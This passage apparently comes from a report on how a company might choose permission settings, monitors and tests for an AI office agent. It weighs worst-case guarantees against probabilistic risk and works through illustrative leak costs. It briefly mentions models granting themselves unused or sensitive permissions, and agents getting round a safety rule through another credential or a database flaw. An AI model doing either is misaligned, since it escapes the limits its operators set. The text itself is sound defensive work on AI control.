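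These figures measure a monitor's interventions, and withholding permissions may reduce the quality of an agent's work by more or less than those interventions do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the loss is hard to predict because the permissions a task needs depend on the plan. An agent could write a report by processing approved records locally, or by sending a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. If the local plan is good enough, denying access to the outside service reduces quality very little. If the agent already uses the outside service, testing only that plan would overstate the loss. The paper recommends measuring how quality changes with the agent's authority across alternative plans.

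Operators also can't rely on a model to choose its own permissions. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites research in which advanced models left out permissions that a task needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Causal gating has a similar weakness. At one setting, half of the simulated tasks that needed authorisation failed.

### Combining guarantees with probabilities

Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm requirements with probabilities. A reactor, for example, has to survive specific accidents under pessimistic assumptions, and a PRA then covers a wider range of possible failures. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, doesn't accept probabilistic assessments for certification because nobody can verify them, although engineers use them for new technologies such as lithium-ion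 batteries.

They propose the same combination for advanced AI, with firm guarantees for harms so severe that their probability "must be zero". That standard is too strict for any real machine, and even SUBSAFE promises only "maximum reasonable assurance". They also admit that AI developers can't yet give such guarantees, because nobody can list every credible accident for a general-purpose model, and a model may find ways around a safety rule. This is less of a problem for permissions, because a database that blocks deletions will block them whichever model sends the command, unless the agent finds another credential or a flaw in the database.

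The main objection to relying on worst cases is that doing so rules out useful access without weighing how likely the harm is. Baheri and Wei note that a filter that allows only stopping is always "safe and useless". Their method therefore removes permitted calls one at a time, favouring those whose removal reduces risk the most for the least lost work.

Suppose, again for illustration, that moving from A to E forces employees to do a fifth of the tasks themselves, at $10 each. Over 100,000 tasks, the change would cost $200,000 and prevent an expected 1.2 leaks. If each leak costs $100,000, the company would spend $200,000 to save an expected $120,000. E becomes worthwhile if a leak costs more than about $167,000. A company that excluded every configuration with a reachable leak would never make this comparison.

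Some of the lost access comes from crude rules. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proves that a fixed list of allowed actions can't block a harmful sequence while allowing each of its steps alone. Suppose reading a confidential document and emailing an outsider are each harmless alone but dangerous in that order. A check that examines only the current call must either allow the email or refuse it, whether or not the agent has read the document. Before rejecting outside email altogether, the company should therefore consider a rule that tracks what the agent has read and blocks outside email only after it has opened a confidential document.

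### A procedure for choosing a configuration

The company can start by listing the losses it won't accept at any likelihood and excluding every configuration in which the agent could cause one. It shouldn't list every loss, or only the least useful configurations will remain. Suppose the company can tolerate an occasional leak but not the destruction of its client archive, and the shell has permission to delete that archive. C and D are then excluded unless the company removes that permission. Excluding D also settles the choice between A and D, the only pair whose order depended on the failure rates.

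It can then use STPA to look for missing scenarios and rank the remaining configurations with fault and event trees. The failure rates should be ranges rather than single values. If the approver misses between 30 and 95 percent of the harmful emails that reach them, and E's address check misses at most 1 percent, E is the safest across the whole range, followed by B and then A, though B is barely safer than A when the approver misses 95 percent. If the ranges of two configurations overlap because of agent behaviour that nobody has measured, the safeguard count is a reasonable way to break the tie.

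The next step is to test the best candidates as whole systems. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains that an agent's success often depends on how its tools, memory and outside services work together, and that the same test can pass once and fail the next time. The company therefore has to run each test repeatedly and check what happened, such as which emails the agent sent outside the company. Few developers seem to do this. The paper cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8 percent of tests covered security, performance, privacy or similar requirements.

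Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that increase exposure to real harm. The office assistant might begin with invented documents, then handle real mail that only colleagues receive, and finally write to clients. They also warn that a collection of safe agents isn't necessarily safe, so a company that connects the assistant to a billing agent should test the two together.

The company should rank the configurations again whenever the model, the tools or the incident record changes. A new model requires new tests of the agent and the monitor, but it doesn't change what the permissions make reachable. A new tool can open a new route, so the company should redo the reachability analysis first. After an incident, it should check whether the tree already contained that path and whether the rates still look plausible. One leak in A's first 10,000 tasks wouldn't be very surprising, since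 its probability under the example's rates is about 11 percent. The probability of three or more is about 0.03 percent, so the company should stop using those rates if that happens.
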